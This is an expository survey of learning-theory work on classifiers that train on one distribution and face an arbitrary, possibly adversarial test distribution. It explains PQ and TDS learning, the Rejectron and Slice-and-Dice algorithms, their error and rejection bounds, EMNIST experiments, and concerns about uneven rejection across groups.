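# Learning under arbitrary distribution shift with the option to abstain

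## Training on one distribution and being tested on any other

A classifier is a function that gives every possible input a label, here always 0 or 1. In supervised learning, an algorithm called the learner builds a classifier from labelled examples. The standard theory of how many examples and how much computing time this takes is the PAC ("probably approximately correct") model, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. It assumes that the training examples and the later test inputs come from the same probability distribution. Learning under distribution shift drops that assumption. The learner trains on inputs from a distribution P and must classify inputs from a distribution Q, which may differ from P in any way. An adversary may even have chosen Q to cause as many mistakes as possible. No algorithm can guarantee accuracy here if it has to label every input. Guarantees become possible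 if the learner may abstain (or "reject"), which means declining to predict on single inputs or on the whole test set.

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives examples of such shifts with and without an adversary. A system that learned to spot abnormal lung scans from images taken before 2019 may miss the abnormalities that COVID-19 causes, because its training data contained none. Spammers keep producing variations on explicit pictures to get them past a filter. They often use crude distortions, such as a large coloured rectangle over the image, whereas most research on adversarial examples assumes changes too small to see.

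### Classes, labels and distances

Learning is impossible without some restriction on the true labelling rule, so theorists assume the rule belongs to a fixed set of classifiers, called the concept class C. One much-studied class is the halfspaces, which label points by which side of a hyperplane they lie on. In the plane, the hyperplane is a straight line, with 1s on one side and 0s on the other. The VC dimension of a class, a measure of its flexibility, is the size of the largest set of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. Intervals on a line, which label points 1 inside and 0 outside, have VC dimension 2, because an interval can contain both, either or neither of two points but cannot contain the outer two of three points without the middle one.

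Labels are realizable when some classifier in C gets all of them right. In the agnostic setting, labels may be arbitrary, and the learner can only aim to do about as well as the best classifier in C. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means finding the classifier in C that makes the fewest errors on a labelled sample. When P equals Q and the labels are realizable, ERM on n examples has an error of roughly the VC dimension divided by n, up to logarithmic factors.

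P(A) is the probability that an input from P falls in the set A, so P(h ≠ f) is the error of a classifier h on P when f is the true rule. Covariate shift means P and Q differ but the same labelling rule holds for both, so a picture that counts as explicit in training also counts as explicit in the test. The total variation distance TV(P, Q) is the largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The distance between the uniform distributions on [0, 1] and [0.2, 1.2] is 0.2, attained by the event "the input exceeds 1".

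### Why a learner that must always predict can fail

In domain adaptation, a learner gets a labelled sample from P and an unlabelled sample from Q, and must output a classifier with low error on Q. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) used simple examples to prove that assuming covariate shift and some resemblance between P and Q is not enough to guarantee success.

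Take 2N evenly spaced points on a line, numbered from 0, and let C be the class of threshold classifiers, which label everything left of some cut 1 and everything else 0. The training distribution P is uniform over the odd-numbered points, all labeled 0, and the test distribution Q is uniform over the even-numbered points, all labeled 1. Covariate shift holds because P and Q share no points, so a single rule can label both. Because the two sets of points alternate, the probabilities that P and Q assign to any interval differ by at most 1/N. Yet the threshold that always predicts 0 fits the training data perfectly and is wrong on every test point.

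With P and Q unchanged, the even-numbered points could be labelled either all 1 or all 0. The learner receives the same data in both cases. Whatever classifier it outputs, the errors in the two cases add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. Ben-David and colleagues use this to prove the theorem that, for every learner and every sample size, some labelling rule produces a test error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. More data of either kind does not help. The construction uses disjoint supports for convenience, but essentially the same argument works if each missing point has a tiny probability.

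The learner can fail even when the joint error λ, the smallest sum of training error and test error that one classifier in C achieves, is small. When the odd and even points have different labels, no threshold fits both, and λ is 1 − 1/N, about as bad as possible. For an example with small λ, let P be spread evenly over [0, 1], with label 1 everywhere except between 0.97 and 0.99, where the label is 0. Let Q lie entirely between 0.99 and 1, on points that alternate with the training points there, and let its labels again be all 1 or all 0. If they are all 1, a cut at 1 errs on 2% of P and none of Q, and if they are all 0, a cut at 0.97 errs on 1% of P and none of Q. So λ is at most 0.02 in either case, but the learner cannot tell which case it is in.

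Reweighting the training examples to resemble the test inputs, a popular remedy, fails on the same construction. It puts all the weight on the last stretch, where the training labels are 1, so the learner predicts 1 on Q. Plain ERM chooses the cut at 0.97, which has the lower training error, and predicts 0 on Q. One of the two methods is therefore wrong on all of Q while the other is right, and the data can't be used to tell which.

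Assuming covariate shift does not help the learner in the worst case. A small λ and a small distance between P and Q are together sufficient for learning. Realizable labels under covariate shift make λ zero, but the distance can still be large. If P lies entirely to the left of 1/2 and every training label is 1, the true cut could be at 1/2 or at 1. Test points from a Q between those values would all be labeled 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. Learning can be hard even when P and Q overlap substantially. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner found that even under very strong assumptions about how the two distributions are related, and with realizable test labels from a small class, the total number of examples a learner needs grows without bound as the domain gets larger.

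### The classical bound and its drawback

The positive result behind "small λ and small distance" is an inequality. For any h in C, with y the true label of an input,

Q(h ≠ y) ≤ P(h ≠ y) + λ + disc(P, Q).

The last term is the discrepancy. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009) gave it that name in *Domain Adaptation*, when they extended a distance already used for classification to other loss functions. It is the largest value of |P(f₁ ≠ f₂) − Q(f₁ ≠ f₂)| over all pairs f₁, f₂ in C. Discrepancy therefore depends only on regions where two classifiers in C disagree, whereas total variation distance depends on every event. In the example of the alternating points, the total variation distance is 1 and the discrepancy is 1/N.

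Let g be the classifier in C that achieves λ. Whenever h is wrong on an input from Q, either g is also wrong or h and g disagree, so Q(h ≠ y) ≤ Q(g ≠ y) + Q(h ≠ g). By the definition of discrepancy, Q(h ≠ g) ≤ P(h ≠ g) + disc(P, Q). On a training input, h and g can disagree only if one of them is wrong, so P(h ≠ g) ≤ P(h ≠ y) + P(g ≠ y). The two errors of g sum to λ, so combining these inequalities gives the bound. For the threshold that always predicts 0 on the alternating points, the bound is 0 + (1 − 1/N) + 1/N = 1, which equals that threshold's test error, so the bound cannot be improved in general.

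The bound is hard to use in practice. The joint error λ depends on test labels that the learner does not have, and Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, notes that it cannot in general be estimated without them. Discrepancy needs no labels, and Mansour and colleagues showed that a moderate number of samples is enough to estimate it when the VC dimension is finite. But its definition ranges over all pairs of classifiers in C, and according to Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, every known algorithm for computing it takes exponential time even for halfspaces and decision trees. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift*, gave the first proof that computing it is hard in general. Total variation distance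 is not a practical substitute, since even testing whether two distributions are close in that sense can take a number of samples exponential in the dimension. For most classes of interest, a user with a trained classifier and unlabelled test inputs therefore has no practical way to find out what the bound implies for those inputs.

### Abstaining, and why it takes unlabelled test data

*Learning When to Stop* (2026), a paper on imitation learning, concludes that a guarantee under arbitrary shift needs either structural assumptions or a learner that can abstain on some inputs. Abstention goes back to Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. In learning theory, Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, studied learners that must make no errors and rarely abstain. Kivinen showed in 1990 that under these requirements, even learning rectangles from uniformly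 distributed inputs takes exponentially many examples. All of this earlier work assumed that the training distribution P equals the test distribution Q. Learners abstained on inputs that were hard to classify, and the rule for abstaining did not have to account for a change in distribution.

Goldwasser and colleagues use intervals on a line to show what changes when Q is arbitrary. Suppose the true rule is an unknown interval and some training examples fall inside it. Every interval consistent with the data contains the stretch between the leftmost and rightmost positive examples and stops before the nearest negative example on either side. The learner can predict 1 on that stretch, predict 0 from the nearest negatives outward, and reject the two gaps in between. It then makes no errors on any test set. The rejected gaps contained none of the n training examples, so P very probably gives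 them little weight, on the order of 1/n. In this example, the learner can choose where to abstain without using the test data.

Suppose all n training examples are negative. The true interval, if nonempty, lies inside one of the n + 1 gaps between neighbouring training points, and the training data don't indicate which. Rejecting every gap would prevent errors, but it would also reject practically every new input, including those from P. Predicting 0 everywhere rejects nothing, but an adversary who finds one point inside the true interval can submit it ten thousand times. The test error is then 100%, even if the classifier is wrong only on a tiny interval. Any selector (the function that decides for each input whether the learner gives or withholds its prediction) that is fixed before the learner sees the test inputs has the same weakness. To be useful, it must accept most of P, so it accepts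 points inside gaps. The true interval may be a tiny region around one of those points, and Q may lie entirely within that region.

Unlabelled test data remove this weakness because the learner can see when many test points fall in the same gap. Let the learner reject every gap that contains more than k test points and predict 0 everywhere else. The true interval lies within a single gap, so the learner makes no errors if it rejects that gap and at most k errors if it doesn't. With 10,000 training examples, 10,000 test points and k = 100, the error is at most 1% of the test set. Fewer than 100 gaps can hold more than 100 test points each, and an average gap has a probability of about 1 in 10,000 under P, so the learner rejects about 1% of P. An adversary who knows the training points and crowds the widest gaps can raise the rejection rate to around 6%. Raising k lowers the rejection rate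 and raises the error, and the two balance when k is near the square root of n. Goldwasser and colleagues obtained the same square-root behaviour for every class of finite VC dimension, with an algorithm called Rejectron that relies on ERM.

The COVID-19 scans fit the same pattern. Each one might look normal on its own, but many similar new scans close together are suspicious as a group. The drawback is that the learner needs the test inputs, or a sample of them, before it decides what to reject, so the method suits work that arrives in batches. When predictions cannot wait, it can still help afterwards, for example when a platform runs its image filter daily and flags the rejected pictures for inspection.

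### PQ learning

Goldwasser and colleagues turned this into a general model. A PQ learner for a class C receives labelled examples from P, with labels from some unknown f in C, and unlabelled examples from Q. It outputs a classifier h and a selector s, where s(x) = 1 means that it gives the prediction h(x) and s(x) = 0 that it rejects x. For any P, any Q and any f in C, two conditions must hold together with probability at least 1 − δ over the samples:

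- Accuracy: Q(s = 1 and h ≠ f) ≤ ε.
- Rejection rate: P(s = 0) ≤ η.

The original definition requires the two quantities to sum to at most ε. The separate η used here follows *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) and makes it easier to trade one quantity against the other. An efficient learner must also run in time polynomial in 1/ε, 1/η and 1/δ. Many later results keep Q arbitrary but fix P to a known distribution such as the Gaussian.

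It may look odd to bound rejections on P when the learner will work on Q. But no learner can promise a low rejection rate on Q. If Q lies wholly outside the region where the training data settle the labels, the only safe course is to reject nearly all of it. A bound on P still excludes the useless learner that rejects everything, and it limits rejections on Q to the extent that Q resembles P. Let R be the set of rejected inputs. By the definition of total variation distance, Q(R) and P(R) differ by at most TV(P, Q), so

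Q(R) ≤ P(R) + TV(P, Q) ≤ η + TV(P, Q).

Kalai and Kanade (2021) remark in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* that the guarantee degrades naturally as the overlap between P and Q shrinks. For example, if P is uniform on [0, 1], Q is uniform on [0.2, 1.2] and η = ε = 0.01, the learner rejects at most 1% + 20% = 21% of Q and so accepts at least 79%. At most 1% of all test inputs are both accepted and wrong, which is at most about 1.3% of the accepted ones.

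The inequality can be very loose. If Q is uniform on [0, 0.1], the total variation distance is 0.9 and the learner can reject up to 91% of Q under the bound, even though every test input comes from a region that P covers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a second bound for such cases. On inputs where the density of Q is at most Λ times that of P, the learner rejects at most a fraction Λη of Q. Here Λ is 10, so the limit drops from 91% to 10%.

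The accuracy condition bounds the probability of accepting an input and mislabelling it, not the error rate among accepted inputs. If the selector accepts only 2% of Q, an ε of 0.01 permits half of the accepted predictions to be wrong. The definition also doesn't bound the error on P, but we can bound it by giving the learner a test sample drawn half from P and half from Q, and halving the error target. The error on the mixture is the average of the errors on P and Q, so if it is at most ε/2, each of them is at most ε.

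The definition also doesn't take into account which test inputs the learner rejects. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using PQ learning where uneven rejection would itself cause harm. For example, a program that classifies gender from photographs, trained mostly on light-skinned faces, could meet both conditions while rejecting most photographs of dark-skinned people. They would prefer that its developers collect more varied training data or not attempt the task.

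### TDS learning

A coarser kind of abstention treats the test set as a unit. In testable learning with distribution shift, or TDS learning, which Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan introduced, the learner receives the same data as a PQ learner. It then either rejects the whole test set or accepts it and outputs a classifier h for all of it. With probability at least 1 − δ it must satisfy two requirements:

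- Soundness: if it accepts, then Q(h ≠ f) ≤ ε.
- Completeness: if P = Q, it accepts.

The definition needs both soundness and completeness, because a learner that always rejects is sound and one that always accepts is complete. The first definition assumed that P was a known distribution. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) also treats the version in which P is arbitrary. Neither version assumes anything about Q. The learner only has to rule out differences between P and Q that would make its own classifier inaccurate. It does not have to establish that P and Q are equal, which could take exponentially many samples.

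Any PQ learner can be converted into a TDS learner. The TDS learner runs the PQ learner, estimates from fresh test inputs how often its selector rejects, and refuses the whole test set if that share is clearly above η. When P equals Q, the share is at most η, so the TDS learner accepts. Whenever it accepts, the error of h on Q is at most ε plus the small share that the selector would have rejected. The TDS guarantee is much weaker, though. In the example with Q uniform on [0.2, 1.2], a PQ learner classifies at least 79% of the test inputs, while a TDS learner may refuse all of them. It could also refuse all of them if Q were uniform on [0.0001, 1.0001], since completeness applies only when P equals Q exactly. A stricter version, tolerant TDS learning, requires the learner to accept whenever TV(P, Q) is at most some tolerance θ.

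## Rejecting test points on which plausible classifiers disagree

Goldwasser and colleagues achieve PQ learning with an algorithm called Rejectron, which first fits a classifier h to the training data. It then searches C for other classifiers that agree with h on every training point but disagree with it on many test points. The learner can't tell from the training data which of them is right, so it rejects the inputs on which they disagree. In what follows, the labels are realizable, d is the VC dimension of C, and the learner has n training examples and n test points.

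### The algorithm

1. Run ERM on the training examples to obtain h. At this stage the selector accepts every input.
2. Give each classifier c in C a score: the share of test points that are still accepted and on which c and h disagree, minus w times the share of training points on which they disagree. The weight w is n + 1. Find the c with the highest score.
3. If that score is at most ε, stop and output h with the current selector.
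4. Otherwise reject every input on which c and h disagree, and go back to step 2.

The final selector accepts an input only if h and all the classifiers found along the way give it the same label. The learner can apply this rule to any input, not just the test points it already has.

Disagreeing with h on a single training point lowers a classifier's score by (n + 1)/n, which is more than it could gain by disagreeing with h on the entire test set. Since h scores 0, the classifier chosen in step 2 agrees with h on all the training points, and Rejectron never rejects a training point. Each round that reaches step 4 rejects more than a fraction ε of the test set, so there are fewer than 1/ε such rounds.

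In the earlier example of intervals with only negative training examples, Rejectron reproduces the rule of rejecting crowded gaps. Suppose ERM returns the classifier h that predicts 0 everywhere. An interval that agrees with h on the training data must fit inside one gap between training points, and its score is the share of test points it contains. Step 2 therefore selects the most crowded gap, and the algorithm stops when no gap holds more than εn accepted test points.

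For halfspaces in the plane, the boundaries of h and c are two crossing lines, and the classifiers disagree on two opposite wedges between them. A simpler method trains one halfspace to separate training points from test points and rejects everything on the test side, but it can miss a dense cluster of test points that no single line separates from the training data. Rejectron can reject such a cluster if it lies in a wedge that contains no training points.

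### One ERM call per round

Step 2 looks like a search through the whole class, but a single ERM call on an artificial sample does the job. The sample contains w copies of each training point with the label that h gives it, and one copy of each accepted test point with the opposite of h's label. If A test points are still accepted, the number of errors that c makes on this sample is

w · (training points where c ≠ h) + A − (accepted test points where c ≠ h) = A − n · score(c).

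The classifier with the fewest errors therefore has the highest score. If n = 100, then w = 101. When all 100 test points are still accepted, h gets every training copy right and every test point wrong, for 100 errors. A classifier that matches h on the training data and differs from it on 30 test points makes 70 errors and scores 0.3. One that differs from h on all 100 test points and on one training point makes 101 errors, so it scores lower than h.

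The ERM subroutine must cope with arbitrary labels, because usually no classifier in C fits the artificial sample perfectly. This is computationally hard for many classes, and Kalai and Kanade later used a weaker subroutine. ERM must also return a classifier from C with the smallest possible error. Klivans and colleagues, in their work on the equivalence of PQ and TDS learning, note that a classifier whose error is within a constant factor of the optimum is not enough for this reduction. The artificial sample is also large and can contain about 100 million examples when n = 10,000.

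The size of the dataset, at least, is easy to reduce by weighting points instead of copying them. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) uses each training point once and gives each of the m test points a weight of 1/(m + 1), so all the test points together still weigh less than one training point. When m = n, the ratio of the weights is the same as the one Rejectron gets by copying.

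### Why both rates fall like the square root of d/n

The bound on errors holds because the true rule f belongs to C and is therefore a candidate in every round. It agrees with h on all the training points, so its score is the share of test points that h mislabels and the selector accepts. When Rejectron stops, no candidate scores above ε, so this share is at most ε. The argument involves no probability and holds for any test set.

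The analysis of rejections compares the training sample with n fresh points from P. Rejectron accepts all the training points but might still reject many of the fresh ones. Suppose the two samples are pooled and the 2n points are split at random into a training half and a fresh half. If a given selector rejects r of the pooled points, the probability that all r land in the fresh half is at most 2⁻ʳ.

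The learner could have ended up with many different selectors, so the proof has to count them. By Sauer's lemma, a standard result about VC dimension, classifiers from C can label 2n points in at most (2n)ᵈ ways. A selector depends on h and at most 1/ε further classifiers, which makes at most 2/ε in all, so there are at most (2n)^(2d/ε) patterns of acceptance and rejection. Multiplying this count by 2⁻ʳ bounds the probability that any of them goes wrong. Setting the product equal to δ and solving for r shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron rejects at most a fraction

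(1/n) · [(2d/ε) · log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ)]

of the fresh points. Leaving out the small last term, the error bound times the rejection bound is 2d·log₂(2n)/n. Halving one doubles the other, and they are equal when each is the square root of that product.

The square root also appears for a learner that knows P and Q exactly. It could reject the region where the density of Q is more than 1/ε times that of P, which has probability less than ε under P. Everywhere else, h's error on Q is at most 1/ε times its error on P. Ordinary learning brings the error on P down to about d/n, so the error on Q is at most about d/(εn). This bound equals the bound on the rejection probability under P when ε is about √(d/n). A real learner can't use this method, because even distinguishing the case where P and Q are identical from the case where they don't overlap takes on the order of √N samples on a domain of N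 points. Rejectron gets the same rate, up to logarithmic factors, without estimating any densities.

A similar counting argument extends the error bound from the given test points to fresh points from Q. The resulting theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ, the error on Q is at most 2ε* and the rejection rate on P is at most ε*, where

ε* = √(8d·ln(2n)/n) + 8·ln(16/δ)/n.

The table gives some values for δ = 0.05. Its last column gives the values from the same kind of counting for ordinary learning, where P = Q and the learner rejects nothing. The rows with d = 101 correspond to halfspaces in 100 dimensions.

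| d | n | Error on Q, at most | Rejection rate on P, at most | Error when P = Q, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 26% | 13% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 3.1% | 1.5% | 0.01% |
| 101 | 1,000,000 | 22% | 11% | 0.4% |
| 101 | 100,000,000 | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.006% |

These are worst-case bounds, and particular classes can do much better. In the interval example with 10,000 training points and k = 100 (ε = 0.01), an adversary who crowded test points into the widest gaps could only raise the rejection rate to about 6%, while the general formula allows 57%.

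### Why no learner can reach d/n

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that the square root is unavoidable for some classes. In their construction, the inputs are positive integers, and C contains the classifiers that predict 1 on exactly d integers. P is uniform on the first 8n integers, and Q is uniform on the first √(8dn). The d integers with label 1 are chosen at random from the range of Q.

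With d = 2 and n = 10,000, P covers 80,000 integers and Q covers 400, two of which have label 1. The training sample contains on average less than an eighth of the 400. With probability at least 1/2, it misses at least 200 of them, including at least one of the two 1s. The learner has no way of telling the missing integers apart, so it may as well treat them all alike:

- If it rejects them, it rejects at least 200/80,000 = 0.25% of P.
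- If it predicts 0 on them, it is wrong on at least 1/400 = 0.25% of Q.
- If it predicts 1 on them, it is wrong on at least 198/400 = 49.5% of Q.

The expected sum of error and rejection rate is therefore at least 0.125%, and in general at least half of √(d/(32n)). If Q were equal to P, predicting 0 on every missing integer would add at most 2/80,000, or 0.0025%, to the error. Q concentrates on 400 integers, so each missed 1 adds 200 times as much error. A narrower Q would increase that error, but rejecting the missing integers would then add less to the rejection rate. The error from predicting 0 and the rejection rate from abstaining are equal when Q's range is √(8dn).

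More unlabelled test data would not help, since the argument holds even if the learner knows Q exactly. To reduce error plus rejection to ε, the learner needs on the order of d/ε² labelled examples. A second construction shows that if an adversary picks the test points individually, the learner also needs on the order of d/ε² test points. The upper and lower bounds match in their dependence on d and n up to a logarithmic factor, but their constants differ greatly. For d = 2 and n = 10,000, the theorem bounds the sum by 39%, about 300 times the lower bound. If the labels are not realizable, and even the best classifier in C may err on a fraction α of both P and Q, the sum can also remain at or above about √(α/8) regardless of the amount of data.

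### An adversary who has seen the classifier

In the PQ model the test points are independent draws from a fixed Q. A spammer can violate this assumption by probing a deployed filter and designing the next batch around its mistakes. Goldwasser and colleagues cover this case with a second guarantee for the same algorithm. The learner first computes h from the training data, and then n honest test points are drawn from P. A "white-box" adversary, who knows the training data, the true rule, h, the honest test points and the learner's code, replaces any number of the honest points with arbitrary inputs. The learner chooses its selector only after this replacement.

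Because there is no longer a distribution Q, the guarantee bounds fractions of the test points. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training data and the honest test points, two bounds hold simultaneously for every replacement the adversary could make. The learner accepts and mislabels at most a fraction ε* of the modified test set, and its selector would reject at most a fraction ε* of the original honest points, where ε* = √(2d·log₂(2n)/n) + log₂(1/δ)/n. The second bound limits what Goldwasser and colleagues call false rejections, which are rejections of test points that the adversary did not change.

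For d = 2, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ε* is 7.6%. If the adversary replaces 3,000 of the 10,000 points, the learner makes at most 760 errors and falsely rejects at most 760 of the 7,000 untouched points. It may also reject all 3,000 replacements, for a total of at most 3,760 rejections.

Rejectron is deterministic if its ERM subroutine is, so this adversary can work out in advance which selector any test set will produce. This doesn't help the adversary, because the error bound holds for every test set and the rejection bound covers every selector the algorithm could be led to choose. The adversary may also add training examples, as long as their labels are correct. These can only shrink the set of classifiers that fit the data, and f always remains in it. The learner only has to raise the weight w above the new number of training examples.

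### Selecting without labels

URejectron, an unsupervised variant, computes the selector from unlabelled data alone. In each round it searches for a pair of classifiers c and c′ in C that agree on all the training inputs and disagree on as many accepted test points as possible, and it rejects the inputs on which they disagree. The guarantee against the white-box adversary still holds with the same ε*, simultaneously for all labelling rules in C. A user can therefore compute one selector and combine it with any separately trained classifier from C that fits the training data. Because the method does not use labels, it also suits tasks with more than two classes.

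The first drawback is that the optimisation problem is harder, because ERM now has to search over "disagreement" functions, which equal 1 where two classifiers c and c′ differ and 0 where they agree. For halfspaces, these functions equal 1 where exactly one of two halfspaces predicts 1.

URejectron also rejects some points whose labels can be inferred from the training labels. Suppose C is the class of intervals, the training points 0.5 and 0.6 both have label 1, and there is no training point between them. A thousand test points fall between 0.52 and 0.58. Every interval that contains both 0.5 and 0.6 also contains these test points, so their label must be 1 and Rejectron accepts them. URejectron doesn't use the training labels, so it can choose classifiers that are incompatible with them. It can take c to be the interval from 0.52 to 0.58 and c′ to be the empty interval. Both predict 0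 on every training input, but they disagree on all thousand test points, so URejectron rejects those points.

### Experiments with handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tried a simplified URejectron on EMNIST, a collection of images of handwritten characters. The training distribution P consisted of the lower-case letters a, d, e, h, l, n, r and t, with 7,000 training images of each. They kept back another 3,000 images of each letter and used these 24,000 as half of each of two test sets. The other half differed:

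- **Repeated errors.** For each letter, they found the first kept-back image that the classifier got wrong and made 3,000 near-copies of it, each with one pixel changed by at most 4 brightness levels out of 256. This imitates a spammer who has found one picture that gets through.
- **Mixed case.** They added 3,000 capitals of each of the same eight letters, where the correct label for "A" is the same as for "a".

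The simplified version runs for a single round. It trains one model to tell training images from test images and rejects the images that this model confidently assigns to the test set. A second model, trained only on P, labels the rest. This labelling model had an error rate of 3.6% on P with random forests and 1.3% with a small neural network. On both test sets, a suitable threshold gave both a low rejection rate on P and a low error rate on the accepted test images. The paper presents these results as trade-off curves and does not single out one threshold.

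For comparison, they ran SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns from the training data alone when to abstain, with a target of accepting 70% of inputs.

| Images | Rejected by SelectiveNet | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lower case (P) | 21.08% | 0.02% |
| Mixed case | 45.89% | 0.81% |
| Repeated errors | 24.04% | 76.78% |

SelectiveNet did well on the capitals. If it rejected the lower-case half of the mixed set at the same rate as samples from P, it must have rejected about 71% of the capitals. It failed on the repeated errors, as can any selector fixed before the test data arrive. The exact size of that failure is unclear, because the figure of 76.78% is hard to reconcile with the description of the test set. If half the images are ordinary and the network rejects 24% overall, near-copies can make up at most 66% of what it accepts, and it makes almost no errors on the ordinary images.

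*Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) adds an experiment on classifying handwritten digits as even or odd. The training images show only the digits 0 to 5, while half of the test images show 6 to 9. URejectron again had a better trade-off between rejections on P and errors on Q than SelectiveNet, this time over a range of SelectiveNet's settings and on images neither method had trained on.

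These experiments support the idea of comparing training and test inputs before deciding what to reject. They don't test the full algorithm, which repeatedly searches for disagreements, and thousands of near-copies of eight images are easy to detect with a model that distinguishes between two sets.

Ginsberg and colleagues came closer to the full algorithm. They consider overfitting the most serious obstacle to using it as written, because a large neural network can often match h on the training data and still contradict it on much of any small test set, even one drawn from P. Their method, Detectron, therefore trains two groups of networks to disagree with h, one on the test set and one on unseen data from P, and compares their rates of disagreement. A clearly higher rate on the test set is evidence of a harmful shift. On image and tabular data, Detectron detected shifts better than existing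 methods, especially with few test examples, and it worked with as few as ten. However, it evaluates the test set as a whole, not single inputs. *Learning When to Stop* extends Rejectron to sequences of actions.

### Unequal rejection across groups

A group of people who are rare in the training data but common in the test data forms the kind of cluster that Rejectron is designed to find. Suppose a group makes up 0.5% of P and 20% of Q. A learner with a rejection limit of 1% on P can reject every member of the group and still satisfy the definition of PQ learning. The bound based on density ratios doesn't prevent this either, because the group is 40 times as common in Q as in P. The bound therefore allows the learner to reject up to 40% of Q, which is twice the size of the group.

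Goldwasser and colleagues grant that abstaining may spare such a group from harmful misclassification, but they warn that it can also hurt the group. The system may withhold labels that would have been correct or single out people who would rather stay anonymous. The option to abstain also gives developers an alternative to collecting representative data. Developers can estimate rejection rates on both P and Q from held-out data, so where group membership is known, they can at least measure the disparity before they deploy the system.

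## Rejecting points with a one-sided learner, and why the task is computationally hard

Rejectron's ERM calls must handle arbitrary labels, which makes them far harder to compute for halfspaces. If some halfspace labels the whole sample correctly, linear programming finds one in polynomial time. If none does, finding the halfspace with the fewest errors is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time on every sample unless P = NP. The obvious exact method tries every hyperplane through d of the n sample points, where d is the dimension. For 1,000 points, that means about 500,000 hyperplanes in two dimensions and 2.6 × 10²³ in ten.

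In their Slice-and-Dice algorithm, Kalai and Kanade replaced ERM with a subroutine that only has to handle noise in one direction. They also proved that any efficient PQ learner for a class yields such a subroutine, so no easier subroutine would be enough.

### Agnostic learning of halfspaces

NP-hardness applies to a learner that must output a halfspace. Tiegel (2022), in *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems*, gave evidence that agnostic learning remains hard even if the learner can output any kind of classifier. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and cryptographers rely on the difficulty of problems such as estimating the length of its shortest nonzero vector. If these problems are hard in the worst case, no polynomial-time learner can beat random guessing by more than a negligible amount on every distribution, even when the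 best halfspace's error rate shrinks to zero as the dimension grows.

The task is easier when the inputs are Gaussian. A known algorithm achieves error within ε of the best halfspace's in time d^O(1/ε²), and Tiegel proved, under the same assumption, that the exponent cannot be much smaller. Rejectron does not benefit from this, because its artificial sample also contains points from Q. As Klivans and colleagues point out, it therefore needs ERM on arbitrary inputs even when P is Gaussian.

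### Reliable learning

Kalai, Kanade and Mansour introduced reliable learning in 2012 for applications where one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. The learner receives examples with arbitrary labels from a distribution D over labelled inputs. A false positive is a prediction of 1 on an example labelled 0, and a false negative is the reverse. Let opt₊ be the lowest false-negative rate of any classifier in C that makes no false positives at all. A positive reliable learner must output a classifier h, not necessarily from C, such that with high probability

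- the false-positive rate of h is at most ε, and
- its false-negative rate is at most opt₊ + ε.

A negative reliable learner meets the same conditions with the roles of 0 and 1 exchanged, and a class is reliably learnable if it has efficient learners of both kinds. The definition assumes that C contains the two constant classifiers, so there is always a classifier to compare the learner with. If flipping all the labels of any classifier in the class gives another classifier in the class, as with halfspaces, a learner of either kind can be turned into one of the other kind.

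For example, suppose the numbers 1 to 10 are equally likely, with label 1 on 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8 and label 0 on the rest. The interval with the fewest errors is 3 to 8, but its only error, on 5, is a false positive, so this interval does not count towards opt₊. The best interval without false positives is 6 to 8, which misses 3 and 4, so opt₊ is 20%.

### How Slice-and-Dice works

Slice-and-Dice first learns a classifier c with low error on P. The training labels are correct, so a reliable learner can do this too. The algorithm then splits the input space into two slices, one where c predicts 0 and one where it predicts 1, and decides separately in each what to reject. In the slice where c predicts 0, it proceeds as follows:

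1. If the slice has probability less than ε under P, reject all of it and stop.
2. If the inputs still accepted in the slice have probability at most ε under Q, stop.
3. Build an artificial sample. Half of it consists of training inputs from the slice with their given labels. The other half consists of test inputs from the slice that are still accepted, all with label 1.
4. Run the positive reliable learner on this sample. The result is a distinguisher, which predicts 1 mainly on inputs that come from the test data.
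5. If the distinguisher predicts 1 on less than a fraction ε/2 of the accepted test inputs in the slice, stop. Otherwise reject every input in the slice on which it predicts 1, and return to step 2.

In the other slice, the test inputs get label 0 and a negative reliable learner determines which inputs to reject. The final classifier predicts c(x) on every input it does not reject.

The split makes the noise one-sided. In Rejectron's artificial sample, each test point has the label opposite to h's prediction, so the true rule f can predict 0 on a point labelled 1 or 1 on a point labelled 0. In the slice where c predicts 0, all test points have label 1 and all training points have the label that f gives them. So f never predicts 1 on an example labelled 0, which makes it one of the classifiers that the reliable learner competes with.

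This limits the errors on Q. In this slice, c is wrong on the accepted test inputs whose true label is 1. Since f predicts 1 on all of them, and the learner's distinguisher may have only slightly more false negatives than f, the distinguisher must predict 1 on at least about as many test inputs as c gets wrong. These may be different inputs, but as long as mistakes are common, each round removes a substantial part of what remains. Once the distinguisher predicts 1 on less than a fraction ε/2 of the accepted test inputs in the slice, c can be wrong on less than a fraction ε of them.

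Rejections on P stay rare because the distinguisher makes few false positives. Each round removes at least a fraction ε/2 of the remaining test inputs, so there are at most M = (2/ε)·ln(1/ε) rounds. The algorithm runs the reliable learner with accuracy ε/(2M), so the training inputs with label 0 that it rejects have total probability at most ε/M in each round and at most ε over all rounds. It may also reject training inputs with label 1, but only where c predicts 0, so these add at most c's error on P.

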